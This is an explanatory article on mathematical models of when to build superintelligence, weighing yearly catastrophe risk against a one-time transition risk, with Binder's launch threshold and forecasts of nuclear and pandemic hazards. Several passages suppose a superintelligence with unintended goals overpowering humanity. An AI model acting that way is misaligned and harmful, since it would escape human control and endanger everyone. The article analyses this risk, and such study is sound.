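# Timing models for advanced AI: yearly risk while waiting against the one-time risk of the transition

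## Risks that grow with waiting and a risk taken once

Timing models for advanced AI are small mathematical models of how long the world should wait before it builds or deploys superintelligence, an AI system that would outdo the best human minds in practically every field. While the world waits, people remain exposed to wars, pandemics and the misuse of existing AI, and a superintelligence might have prevented some of this harm. But waiting could also help, because it gives researchers more time to work out how to build the system safely. The philosophers and economists who write these models put numbers on the harm and the benefit of waiting and solve for the best delay.

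Proposals for when to build superintelligence range from as fast as possible, with no deliberate delay, to an indefinite ban. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose researchers had written a gloomy 2025 forecast of AI development, called for holding off until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban with no end date in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nick Bostrom, who argues against them in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), notes that they do seem to favour building it eventually, presumably after a very long time.

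### State risk and transition risk

A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. The stock example is an asteroid impact. Unless someone finds a way to deflect asteroids, one of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen. A transition risk comes from passing from one condition to another, and it counts once. The usual example is the launch of a superintelligence, which might turn out to have goals its makers never intended and enough power to act on them. That danger begins with the launch, so waiting ten years to launch adds nothing to it but does add ten years of state risk.

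Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, drew the distinction in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), using the term "step risks". Toby Ord, also an Oxford philosopher, preferred "transition risk" for the same idea in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020). *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Bostrom with the idea but notes that Nick Beckstead mentioned it in 2013. The entry explains that a state risk gives people a standing reason to leave the state sooner, while a transition risk creates no presumption for hurrying or for holding back, and the right pace depends on how delay affects that particular transition.

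The entry then argues that most existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, lies in transitions. The argument is that natural risks tend to be state risks, human-made risks tend to be transition risks, and human-made risks make up the large majority of the total on Ord's estimates. This inference is too quick, because human-made risks can also persist from year to year. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, but the danger from them has continued every year since 1945, rising and falling with relations between the nuclear powers. Ord told Andy Fitch, in an interview about the book, that ruling out great-power war would remove perhaps a tenth of the coming century's existential risk, and the risk of such a war looks much more like a state risk than a transition risk.

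Treating the transition as a single launch is also a simplification, since superintelligence may arrive through a long series of advances and deployments. Bostrom acknowledges this in his 2026 paper. He models a discrete event because it makes the trade-off easier to see, and he expects the same structure to apply to messier cases.

### How a yearly risk adds up

A hazard rate is the probability per year that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. Let h be the interim hazard, the yearly rate of catastrophe from misuse, conflict and other causes before the transition. If h is constant, the chance of getting through t years without a catastrophe is e^(−ht), and the accumulated risk is 1 − e^(−ht).

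At 0.1% a year, the risk over 20 years comes to about 2%. At 1% a year it comes to about 18%, rather than 20%, because each year's risk applies only if civilisation has survived the years before it. Over a century, the same two rates give about 9.5% and 63% (own calculations). A difference of less than one percentage point in yearly risk can therefore determine whether disaster is unlikely or likely over a century.

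The yearly risk h need not stay constant, and Bostrom expects it to rise as powerful technologies other than AI are developed. If h starts at 0.1% and doubles every five years, it reaches 1.6% after 20 years. The accumulated risk is then about 10%, five times the 2% that would accumulate at a constant 0.1% (own calculation).

The same formula gives a risk of 1.4% at the lower constant rate and 13% at the higher one for the fourteen years from 2026 to 2040, the AI Futures Project's date (own calculation). These figures overstate the risk the proposal adds, because they include years that would pass before superintelligence arrived even without the proposal.

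Transition risk, written q, is a one-time probability rather than a yearly rate. A world that waits 20 years at 0.1% risk a year and then takes a 10% transition risk has a 0.98 × 0.90, or about 88%, chance of getting through both. If it had launched immediately at the same 10% risk, its chance would have been 90% (own calculation). Waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers q enough to offset the risk accumulated over those 20 years.

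### Why AI raises the question

This arithmetic applies to any risky move out of a risky situation. AI is a harder case because it may affect both the risk of waiting and the risk of the transition.

AI that falls well short of superintelligence may raise h by making dangerous tools easier to get. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, lists new destructive technologies such as bioweapons among the challenges of very rapid AI progress, alongside the more familiar risk of misaligned AI overpowering humanity. Superintelligence could itself cause extinction, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) stresses. But a superintelligence that did what people wanted might greatly lower h, for example by countering bioweapons or helping governments stay out of wars. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering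 a dangerous operation. Without the operation, the patient faces a small risk of death each day, which adds up over time. The operation may kill the patient at once, and a better surgeon may or may not be available next year.

A successful transition to superintelligence may not remove the dangers people face while waiting for it. In a talk on why experts disagree about superintelligence, Michael Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the power it would confer and the lower barriers to building dangerous technologies, whether or not any system goes rogue. If he is right, the AI could do as its operators ask and still leave people with much of the old danger, or more of it. The part of the interim hazard that would remain after a successful transition is called the residual hazard. Setting it to zero means assuming that a successful transition would eliminate all of the interim hazard.

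People also disagree about which risk is bigger. In 2014 Bostrom judged the state risks of the pre-AI world to be low compared with the step risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on his book. The notes also give Kenzi Amodei's objection, which is based on the "Great Filter". Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars and have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so at least one step between a bare star and a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step lies in humanity's future, something is likely to stop humanity too. A runaway AI that colonised space would be as visible as a civilisation that did, so it probably isn't the filter, and people should worry more about whatever comes before AI.

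The argument is clever but helps very little in estimating h. It can place the hard step in the future only by relying on a contested style of reasoning about one's own place among possible observers. Commenters on the notes also pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers and then never leave the planet. They added that the known pre-AI dangers don't look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which is some reason to think the hard step (perhaps the origin of life) is already past.

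### What goes into a timing model

A timing model needs four inputs:

- **The interim hazard, h.** This is the price of a year's wait, in probability of catastrophe.
- **The transition risk now, q0.** This is the chance that a launch today would end in catastrophe.
- **The rate of safety progress, s.** This is the yearly proportional rate at which waiting lowers transition risk. An s of 10% removes about a tenth of whatever risk is left each year, which is different from taking off ten percentage points. A transition risk of 20% falls to about 18% after one year and to about 7% after ten (own calculation).
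- **What the model maximises.** It could be the probability that humanity survives, the years of life that people now alive can expect, or some economist's measure of welfare that also counts consumption.

The output is the optimal delay, the value of t at which the chosen quantity is largest.

Nobody can measure the first three inputs directly, but evidence can still inform arguments about them. The fourth is a matter of ethics, mainly of whose welfare counts. On a person-affecting view, as the term is used here, only the welfare of people who already exist counts. An impersonal view also includes people who may exist in the future. Bostrom worked out what that choice means for technological delay long before anyone had written down a timing model.

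### Astronomical waste

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like an argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, each star might power about 10⁴² computer operations per second, and a human brain needs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. If simulated minds can live worthwhile lives, delaying colonisation of the supercluster by a century loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or some 10²⁹ per second. If we instead count only biological humans, and assume ten billion around each star, the loss still exceeds ten trillion potential lives per second. If those lives count, bringing colonisation forward by one second would seem to do more good than almost any charity could.

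Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades, so delay wastes a minute fraction of the future's potential value, whereas an existential catastrophe wastes all of it. Bostrom estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. A figure of 10 million follows if the usable future lasts a billion years and yields value at a steady rate, since 1% of a billion years is 10 million years (own calculation). For a utilitarian who counts future people equally, maximising expected utility therefore amounts to minimising existential risk, and safety should take priority over speed wherever the two conflict.

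Bostrom says that delay would still mean an enormous loss if the future were discounted somewhat, which seems right. But discounting has a much larger effect on how long a delay is worth accepting for a given gain in safety. With a constant discount rate of 1% a year, each year of delay loses about 1% of the future's value, so a percentage point of safety justifies roughly one year of delay instead of 10 million (own calculation, for a world otherwise nearly sure to survive). Utilitarians commonly reject this kind of discounting, and they have to reject it more or less completely to keep Bostrom's ratio.

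The billions of years are also an assumption. The philosopher David Thorstad, in a paper that Riley Harris summarises, finds that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. Under a constant hazard of 1% a year, a civilisation can expect to last about another 100 years (own calculation), so saving it from one danger today gives it roughly one more century. The stakes are vast only if the hazard falls close to zero at some point and stays there. Timing models usually rely on a successful transition to superintelligence to lower the hazard this way, so Nielsen's doubt about residual hazard affects how much a successful transition is worth as well as when to attempt it.

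Putting safety ahead of speed doesn't always mean waiting. Bostrom argues that lost time matters very little on an impersonal view, but waiting still carries risk. If the yearly risk h is high and safety research is getting nowhere, launching early may minimise existential risk. On this view, delay does harm almost entirely through h, so deciding whether to wait means comparing one risk of catastrophe with another.

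For somebody with a person-affecting view, the passing of time does matter, because people die during it. Bostrom thought in 2003 that there was at least a small chance of some people then alive surviving to enjoy what advanced technology could bring, including greatly extended lives. A person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh the chance that those people die of old age first against the chance that a catastrophe kills them all, and he offered no general answer. (The phrase "astronomical waste" has since drifted. Writers often use it for the value that extinction would destroy, as *Astronomical waste*, the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, complains, whereas Bostrom meant the cost of delay.)

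The 2003 paper contains no rate of safety progress and no optimal date. In 2021, Damon Binder supplied a minimal model with both, which weighs accumulated state risk against a single transition risk. Economists approached the problem through growth theory. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) takes up the idea of a "time of perils", a once-in-history period in which civilisation either secures its stability or perishes. In Charles Jones's 2024 model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth and might kill everyone. Bostrom returned to the subject in 2026 with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a set of models for people now alive. In a note above the online post, he says that he had meant to include an impersonal analysis too, but set it aside for length and might never get to it.

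## The basic rule for when to stop waiting

In Damon Binder's 2021 model, the only decision is when to launch a superintelligence, and the only goal is to give humanity the best chance of a good long-term future.

### Survival and success

With a constant h, the chance of a good outcome, P, is the chance of surviving a wait of t years times the chance that the launch then succeeds:

P = e^(−ht) × (1 − q)

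Each year of waiting reduces the chance of surviving until launch by a fraction h, while a year of safety work raises the chance that the launch succeeds. Because P is the product of these two chances, waiting raises P as long as the chance of success grows by a larger fraction per year than h. The best launch date is when that growth rate has fallen to h; after that, waiting lowers P.

The yearly change in q, written q′, is negative while safety improves. The derivative of P is e^(−ht) × (−q′ − h(1 − q)), which is positive exactly when −q′/(1 − q) is larger than h.

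Suppose a launch today would succeed with probability 80%, and another year of work would raise that to 81%. This is a relative gain of 1.25%, so waiting the year is worthwhile if the yearly hazard h is below roughly 1.25%. If the year instead raised the chance of success from 40% to 41%, the relative gain would be 2.5%, and waiting would be worthwhile at up to twice the hazard (own calculations), because surviving another year is worth less when the launch at the end of it will probably fail.

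Binder also derives a shortcut. Waiting is worthwhile at any current success chance q if a year's work raises q by more percentage points than that year's interim hazard. This works because q can't exceed 100%, so its proportional gain is never smaller than its gain in percentage points.

Bostrom summarises Binder's optimum as the point where the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, h. That rate is the proportional growth of the success chance, not s, which is the rate at which the risk shrinks. When the risk q is 1% and s is 10% a year, waiting a year lowers the risk by about 0.1 percentage points, so the success chance grows by only about 0.1%.

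A simpler rule of thumb compares levels of risk. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and tends to raise it if the risk from AI is relatively low. This can give the opposite answer to Binder's rule. Suppose the transition risk is 5% and the interim hazard is 0.1% a year, which adds up to 9.5% over a century. AI is the smaller danger, so comparing levels favours hurrying. But if s is 10%, the first year of waiting lowers q by about half a point and adds only a tenth of a point of interim risk, and Binder's rule gives a delay of 16 years (own calculation). Comparing levels ignores how fast q can fall, and in Binder's model the fall in q is the only reason to wait.

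### What Binder assumes

Binder assumes that people could launch a superintelligence at any time. Nobody can do so yet, but this changes the best launch date only if the best delay is shorter than the wait until a launch becomes possible. If a launch becomes possible only in ten years and the best delay is thirty, the launch date stays the same. If the best delay is five years, the world should launch in ten, as soon as it can. The chance that an attempt fails to produce a working system also matters little, as long as failure has only minor consequences.

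In the model, a launch either leads to a future in which humanity achieves its full potential or causes extinction. Binder leaves out fates worse than extinction and the possibility that some good futures are much better than others. The second omission would bias the rule toward launching too early if waiting tended to make a good future better as well as more likely.

In this model, a successful launch also ends all risk. Nielsen's worry about residual hazard applies directly here, but the rule is easy to fix by counting in h only the yearly risk that a successful launch would remove. Any risk that would continue at the same rate after a success cancels out of the comparison, because over any fixed period long enough to include the launch, people face it whether they launch early or late.

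Finally, only the chance of a good outcome counts. People who die of old age during the wait have no effect on P, and neither does anything good or bad that happens before the launch. Ignoring all this is defensible on an impersonal view because, as Bostrom argued in 2003, a few decades are a negligible share of the future at stake. It can also fit a person-affecting view, though less obviously. Bostrom's formula for people now alive, which uses their yearly death rate in place of h, becomes Binder's formula if a successful launch reduces mortality to zero, because the years before the launch are then negligible compared with the unlimited life each person could gain.

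The model also treats h, q and s as known from the start, so its answer is a fixed date. Bostrom makes the same simplification in his early models, where nobody gets any evidence about a system's safety beyond what steady progress implies. If tests could show that a system was safer or more dangerous than expected, a sensible planner would let the date depend on the results.

### The launch threshold

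To get a number out of the rule, one has to say how q changes over time. Binder supposes that it falls exponentially, so that q = q0 × e^(−st). Other paths are possible, and they can change the answer a good deal. On this one, the yearly fall in q is sq, and waiting pays as long as

sq/(1 − q) > h

Multiplying both sides by 1 − q gives sq > h − hq. Collecting the terms in q gives q(h + s) > h, so waiting pays while q is above the launch threshold:

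q* = h/(h + s)

The best delay is the time q takes to fall from q0 to q*. Setting q0 × e^(−st) equal to q* and solving for t gives

t = (1/s) × ln(q0/q*)

If q0 is already at or below q*, the best delay is zero.

In Binder's own illustration, s is 10% and h is 0.1% a year. The threshold is 0.1/10.1, or about 1%. At that level of risk, another year of safety work would remove about a tenth of a percentage point of transition risk, and the year would cost about a tenth of a percentage point in interim risk. (An actor who cares mainly about its own survival may face a larger h than humanity does, and so would accept a higher q*.)

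The initial risk q0 has no effect on the threshold. Whether transition risk starts at 80% or 20%, launch should come when it has fallen to the same 1%, though the wait is about 14 years longer from 80% (own calculation). People who disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be today can therefore agree on the level of risk at which to launch, provided they agree on h and s.

The threshold q* depends only on the ratio of h to s. If both were ten times as large, q* would stay the same and the delay would be a tenth as long.

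### A worked example

This example assumes a transition risk of 20% today and a rate of safety progress of 10% a year. An immediate launch therefore has an 80% chance of success. The table covers several values of h without assessing the evidence for them (own calculations).

| Interim hazard h, per year | Launch threshold q* | Best delay | Chance of a good outcome at the best date |
|---|---|---|---|
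| 0.1% | 1.0% | 30 years | 96.1% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 14 years | 88.6% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 8 years | 84.0% |
| 2% | 16.7% | 2 years | 80.3% |
| 2.5% | 20% | none | 80.0% |

At h = 0.1%, the threshold is 0.001/0.101, or 0.99%. The starting risk is 20.2 times the threshold. The natural logarithm of 20.2 is 3.006, and dividing that by 0.1 gives a delay of just over 30 years. Humanity has a 97.0% chance of surviving the delay and then a 99.0% chance of a successful launch.

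Most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first decade, when P rises from 80% to 91.7%. The second decade adds 3.7 points and the third adds 0.7. If the world waits a fourth decade, P falls to 95.7% (own calculations). So at this hazard, launching ten years before or after the best date lowers P by less than one percentage point, whereas launching at once lowers it by sixteen.

At h = 1% the threshold is 0.01/0.11, or 9.1%. The starting risk is only 2.2 times that, so the delay shrinks to about 8 years. Waiting the full 30 years would give a P of 73%, which is worse than launching immediately (own calculation).

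The optimal delay reaches zero at h = 2.5%. At the start, safety work removes a tenth of the 20% risk per year, or 2 percentage points, which raises the 80% chance of success by 2.5% in relative terms. An interim hazard of 2.5% cancels that gain, and later years of safety work would produce smaller gains.

Residual hazard can change these answers considerably. If h were 1% but a successful launch removed only half of it, the rule would use 0.5%, and the best delay would be 14 years instead of 8 (own calculation).

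### Very fast and very slow safety progress

Faster safety research lengthens the best delay up to a point, then shortens it. With q0 at 20% and h at 0.1%, the best delay is zero at any s up to 0.4%. It then rises steeply, to 36 years at an s of 0.5% and a peak of about 80 years at an s of about 1.2%, before falling to 46 years at 5%, 30 years at 10% and just under 14 years at 30% (own calculations).

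The reason is that s enters the formula for the delay in two places. A higher s lowers the threshold, because each year of waiting makes the launch safer by a larger amount. It also brings q down to any given threshold sooner. When progress is very slow, waiting does more harm than good from the first year on. At an s of 0.4%, a year of work removes 0.08 percentage points of risk, which raises an 80% chance of success by 0.1% in relative terms and exactly offsets the loss from waiting that year. When progress is very fast, the threshold is far below the starting risk, but q reaches it quickly.

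The best delay can therefore be long even when its benefit is small. With an s of 1.2%, the best delay is 80 years, and it raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to only 85%. With an s of 30%, the best delay is 14 years, and the chance reaches 98% (own calculations). Someone who favours a delay of many decades because safety research is hard may be right about the length, but in this model the delay would improve the chance of a good outcome rather little.

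Bostrom finds the same pattern in his model of expected life-years, where the longest delays occur when safety progress is somewhat slow but not negligible. This complicates any argument over pauses, because two people can both favour an early launch, one because they think safety research makes fast progress and the other because they think it makes almost none. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

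In Bostrom's model, unlike Binder's, never launching can also be the best choice for people now alive. This happens when the initial risk is extremely high and safety research barely reduces it, because launching would put decades of ordinary life at risk. In Binder's model those decades have no value, and never launching is the worst option if the hazard is constant.

### Whether a permanent hazard justifies any gamble

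Binder concludes from the model that if the interim hazard never drops below some positive floor, humanity should eventually launch its superintelligence, no matter how dangerous it is. Such a hazard will destroy humanity sooner or later, so even a launch with a 1% chance of success is better than never launching.

The best delay also can't exceed ln(1/(1 − q0))/h, whatever path q takes. Even if waiting made the launch perfectly safe, P would only equal the chance of surviving the delay, e^(−ht), and the delay is worthwhile only if that is at least 1 − q0, the success chance today. With q0 at 20%, the limit is about 22 years at an interim hazard of 1% and about 223 years at 0.1%. With q0 at 99%, it is about 4,600 years at 0.1% (own calculations).

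The argument is valid given its assumptions. But for low hazards or very dangerous systems, "eventually" may be thousands of years away, and the argument requires the hazard to persist throughout. More generally, Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that civilisation has some chance of surviving indefinitely if and only if its hazard, summed over all future years, is finite. The sum is infinite for any constant hazard, however small, and also for one that falls in proportion to 1/t, because it approaches zero too slowly. It is finite for a hazard that halves at regular intervals.

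Suppose h starts at 0.1% a year and halves every 50 years for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. The cumulative hazard is then 0.072, and humanity has a 93% chance of surviving indefinitely without launching (own calculation). If such survival counts as a good outcome and safety work could never bring q below 7%, not launching at all would be better than launching on any date.

Whether h could fall like this is an empirical question, and there are some reasons to think it might. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that some technologies, such as vaccines, make people less vulnerable. In the abstract of a December 2025 version of their paper, they add that wealth can lower risk by making a planner willing to pay more for safety. They also show that stagnation is fatal in their basic model, because a world stuck at one level of technology keeps the same positive hazard forever. That supports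 Binder's argument only if holding back superintelligence means holding back all other technology. A ban on superintelligence need not stop work on vaccines, for instance, though that work would go without any help a superintelligence could have given.

Asteroids and supervolcanoes will keep the hazard from ever reaching zero, but the risk from natural hazards is tiny. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that puts humanity's natural extinction rate below 1 in 870,000 a year. If that were the only hazard left, the limit on the delay for a 20% transition risk would be nearly 200,000 years (own calculation). Any gamble would still be worth taking eventually, but knowing that wouldn't help anyone decide what to do this century.

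### A test of the next step only

The rule compares the benefit of a short further delay with the risk it adds. When the yearly risk h is constant and the transition risk q falls exponentially, this comparison is enough to find the best date, because the growth rate of the success chance, sq/(1 − q), falls steadily as q falls. It therefore crosses h only once, and P has a single peak.

On other paths P can fall for a while and then rise again. Binder acknowledges this in a footnote, and the effect can be large. Suppose that q0 is 20%, h is 0.1%, and safety researchers make no progress for ten years, after which q falls by 10% a year. The success chance isn't growing during those ten years, so the rule favours launching immediately, with an 80% chance of success. Waiting 40 years instead would give a 95% chance (own calculation).

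The rule can fail in the same way when the hazard changes. Let s be 10% from the start, but suppose an international crisis keeps h at 3% a year for five years, after which h drops to 0.1%. During the crisis the threshold is 23%, above the 20% transition risk, so under the rule, humanity should again launch at once. But if humanity waits out the crisis and launches in year 30, its chance of a good outcome is 83%, compared with 80% if it launches at once. The 83% already accounts for the 14% risk from the first five years (own calculation).

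Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows that the problem also arises when waiting is worthwhile today. He credits Binder and Bostrom with the underlying condition and restates it for a laboratory that can pause partway through building more capable systems. A month's pause is worth mA − w, where A is the total catastrophe hazard over the rest of development, m is the fraction of A that a month's safety research removes, and w is the hazard during that month. Loosely, m corresponds to s, A to the transition risk and w to h, but w includes only the hazard from AI already in use and leaves out wars and pandemics.

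His numerical scenario takes its main judgments from the AI Futures Project. These include a 75% chance of catastrophe over an 18-month run at full speed, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At the start of the run, a month's pause removes about 0.119 from the cumulative hazard and adds only 0.002. A pause continues to remove more hazard than it adds until almost month 16. By then the current system is itself dangerous, and little of the run's hazard remains.

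Gan warns that an inequality of this kind can't rank distant dates against each other. He tries a variant in which stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive and half of early safety knowledge goes out of date by the end of the run. In this variant, a twelve-month pause that moves research computing power into safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe by 44.8 percentage points if it begins immediately, and by 47.9 points if it begins after about nine months of development. These figures are illustrative and fitted to other people's guesses, but they illustrate the logical point well.

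## The yearly risk from misuse and conflict

Binder's rule uses the interim hazard, h, to calculate a launch date, but nobody has measured h, and hardly anyone has tried to forecast it. Forecasters estimate related risks, such as the chance of a nuclear war that kills ten million people. In Binder's model, h includes only disasters from which humanity never recovers and which a successful launch would have prevented. Most published forecasts are therefore much too large to use as h, and some are also too large because they include the risk from superintelligence itself.

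### From an event to a hazard

The estimate for each kind of event is the product of three factors: the yearly chance of the event, the severity share (the fraction of such events from which humanity would never recover), and the fraction of the danger that a successful transition would remove. The sum of these estimates is h.

If a war has a 1% chance of breaking out each year, and one such war in twenty would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, the severity share is 5% and the existential hazard is 0.05% a year. If a successful transition would end such wars, h is the full 0.05%. With the earlier example's transition risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the launch threshold is 0.5% and the best delay is about 37 years. Someone who mistook the 1% chance of war for h would launch after 8 years, with the transition risk still at 9%. A severity share of 1% would lengthen the delay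 to 53 years, and a share of 50% would shorten it to 14 (own calculations).

The share of the hazard that a successful transition removes can matter just as much. With an existential hazard of 1% a year, the best delay rises from 8 years to 14 if the transition removes only half of the hazard, as in the earlier example, and to 21 if it removes a quarter (own calculation). These figures assume that the remaining hazard lasts until a fixed date, say 2200, and that the aim is to survive until then. Without an end date, a constant remaining hazard would make the chance of surviving forever zero whether or not the transition is delayed, so the model couldn't rank the two options.

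The fraction h would be negative if Nielsen's worry proved right and a successful transition made the world more dangerous from year to year. In that case, launching would never be justified under the rule.

Errors in the three factors multiply, but as long as h is much smaller than s, the best delay changes only logarithmically with h. Making h ten times larger shortens the delay by ln(10)/s, which is 23 years when s is 10% (own calculation). The effect is the same whether the factor of ten comes from the chance of war or from the severity share.

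### What forecasters have estimated

Forecasts have different end dates, so comparing them requires converting each to a yearly rate. A probability p over n years corresponds to a constant rate of −ln(1 − p)/n.

Ord's figures in *The Precipice* are one philosopher's considered judgement, and he asks readers to rely only on their order of magnitude. He puts the total existential risk over the century to 2120 at 1 in 6, or 0.18% a year. His estimates for individual risks include 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. The last two come to 0.034% and 0.001% a year (own calculations). Ord counts only catastrophes that permanently destroy humanity's potential, so his numbers already include the severity share.

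The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from June to October 2022 from 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1% for the same two outcomes. The extinction forecasts work out to 0.08% a year for the experts and 0.013% for the superforecasters. Using these rates as h in the 20% example gives best delays of about 32 and 50 years (own calculations).

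The two groups had four months and a financial or other incentive to persuade each other, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither changed the other's views much. More discussion alone is therefore unlikely to close the gap between 32 and 50 years.

Surveys about nuclear war cover outcomes far less severe than extinction. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year (own calculations). A sample of the American public said 10%. The experts' number is an average over calm years and very dangerous ones. The experts thought that violent conflict between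 Russia and NATO would triple the risk and that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. They gave such an invasion a 25% chance by 2030.

Williams and colleagues also list older surveys. In 1997, 11 nuclear experts gave a median 29% chance that somebody would use nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years. In 2005, 79 security experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%. No attack occurred in that period, which is consistent with a 20% forecast.

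For biology, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 top forecasters. The institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, asked them to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risk on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the lowest estimate in the range. In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* (2024), he puts the yearly chance of human extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion.

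| Outcome | Forecasters | Forecast | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack within ten years | Security experts, 2005 | 20% | 2.2% |
| Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | Nuclear experts, 1997 | 29% | 0.68% |
| Human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 in 2028 | Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2025 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| At least 10 million nuclear deaths before 2045 | Williams and colleagues, experts, 2024 | 5% | 0.25% |
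| The same | Superforecasters, 2024 | 1% | 0.05% |
| Death of over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Tournament experts, 2022 | 20% | 0.29% |
| The same | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 9% | 0.12% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2120 | Ord, 2020 | 1 in 6 | 0.18% |
| Human extinction by 2100 | Tournament experts, 2022 | 6% | 0.08% |
| The same | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 1% | 0.013% |
| Extinction from nuclear war, yearly average for 2025–2050 | Grilo, 2024 | 6 in a trillion | 6 in a trillion |

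(The two older surveys' yearly rates come from Williams and colleagues, and the other conversions are own calculations.)

Much of the spread comes from the choice of outcome, but good forecasters also disagree widely about a single outcome. In March 2022, eight people with excellent records estimated the chance of dying within a month from a Russian nuclear weapon detonated over London. Their answers ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a factor of four million (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Planners who rely on a median should know that it hides this kind of disagreement.

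### How many catastrophes would be final

Dividing the tournament's extinction forecasts by its catastrophe forecasts gives a crude estimate of the share of catastrophes that would cause extinction, which is 30% for the experts and 11% for the superforecasters (own calculation). Both figures include AI catastrophes, which people tend to regard as unusually likely to cause extinction. The superforecasters' share is much lower for nuclear war alone. Their forecasts to 2050 imply a yearly risk of 0.063% for a nuclear catastrophe and about 0.00036% for extinction from nuclear war, so fewer than 1 in 100 nuclear catastrophes would cause extinction (own calculation).

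Grilo's estimate is lower still. He starts with a 1.31% yearly chance that somebody detonates a nuclear weapon in war, which he takes from the forecasting site Metaculus. He multiplies this by a 4.22% chance that such a war would leave the world short of food and a one in a million chance that the shortage would lead to extinction, which gives about 5.5 in ten billion. He averages this with a far smaller number drawn from the record of past wars and gets 6 in a trillion.

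Grilo's first two steps imply a 0.055% yearly chance of a global food shortage, close to the superforecasters' rate for a nuclear catastrophe. If he had put the chance of extinction after a food shortage at 1% instead of one in a million, his result would have been 5.5 in a million, slightly above the superforecasters' extinction rate (own calculations). So most of the disagreement is about the severity share.

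Grilo bases his one-in-a-million figure on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. A commenter objected that this lifespan covers all conditions, whereas the estimate should be the chance of extinction given a famine. The commenter added that, by the same reasoning, nuclear war would pose no extinction risk, since the yearly chance would be one in a million with or without it. Grilo replied that humans are in the position of a random mammal species only when food runs that short. Still, it would be odd if a sudden worldwide famine were no more dangerous than an average year for an average mammal.

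Another commenter asked whether anyone could make 170 billion independent predictions with this much confidence and be wrong only once. The commenter said that before the 2008 financial crisis, a standard model would have put the chance of what then happened to mortgage securities at something like 10⁻²⁰⁰. Grilo answered that for the superforecasters to be right, his model would have to be missing 99.9998% of the risk. That would not be surprising, because when a model's estimate is this small, the chance that the model is wrong is far larger than the estimate itself. Grilo also lowers his result by taking the geometric mean of his two estimates. The arithmetic mean would have been 47 times higher (own calculation).

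None of this makes nuclear war likely to cause extinction directly. One of Grilo's critics agrees, but argues that most of the existential risk from nuclear war is indirect. The critic says a war that wrecked Russia and the NATO countries could end international cooperation, release hidden stocks of bioweapons, and leave a dictatorship to build powerful AI and entrench itself permanently. Grilo answers that there is little research on how likely such a regime would be, and that he wouldn't be surprised if the chance of nuclear war leading to one were below 1 in 100 million this century.

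If the critic is right, a severity share that counts only extinction is too low. A war could also make the later transition more dangerous. A war that humanity survives but that adds ten percentage points to q reduces the chance of a good outcome about as much as a war with a severity share of a tenth or slightly more (own calculation).

The share can also change over time. A comment on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* points out that the world had about 14,000 nuclear weapons at the time of the comment, down from over 70,000 at the height of the Cold War. American military spending was then about a tenth of the economy and has since fallen to about a thirtieth, so the great powers could afford far larger arsenals if they began another arms race.

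### What past survival can tell

People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years without going extinct, which rules out very high values of h but is only weak evidence about the range that matters here. The chance of surviving those 81 years would be 44% at an existential hazard of 1% a year, 92% at 0.1% and 99% at 0.01%. Survival therefore favours 0.1% over 1% by only about two to one, and it barely distinguishes 0.1% from 0.01%. In the 20% example, hazards of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% give best delays of 8, 30 and 53 years respectively (own calculations).

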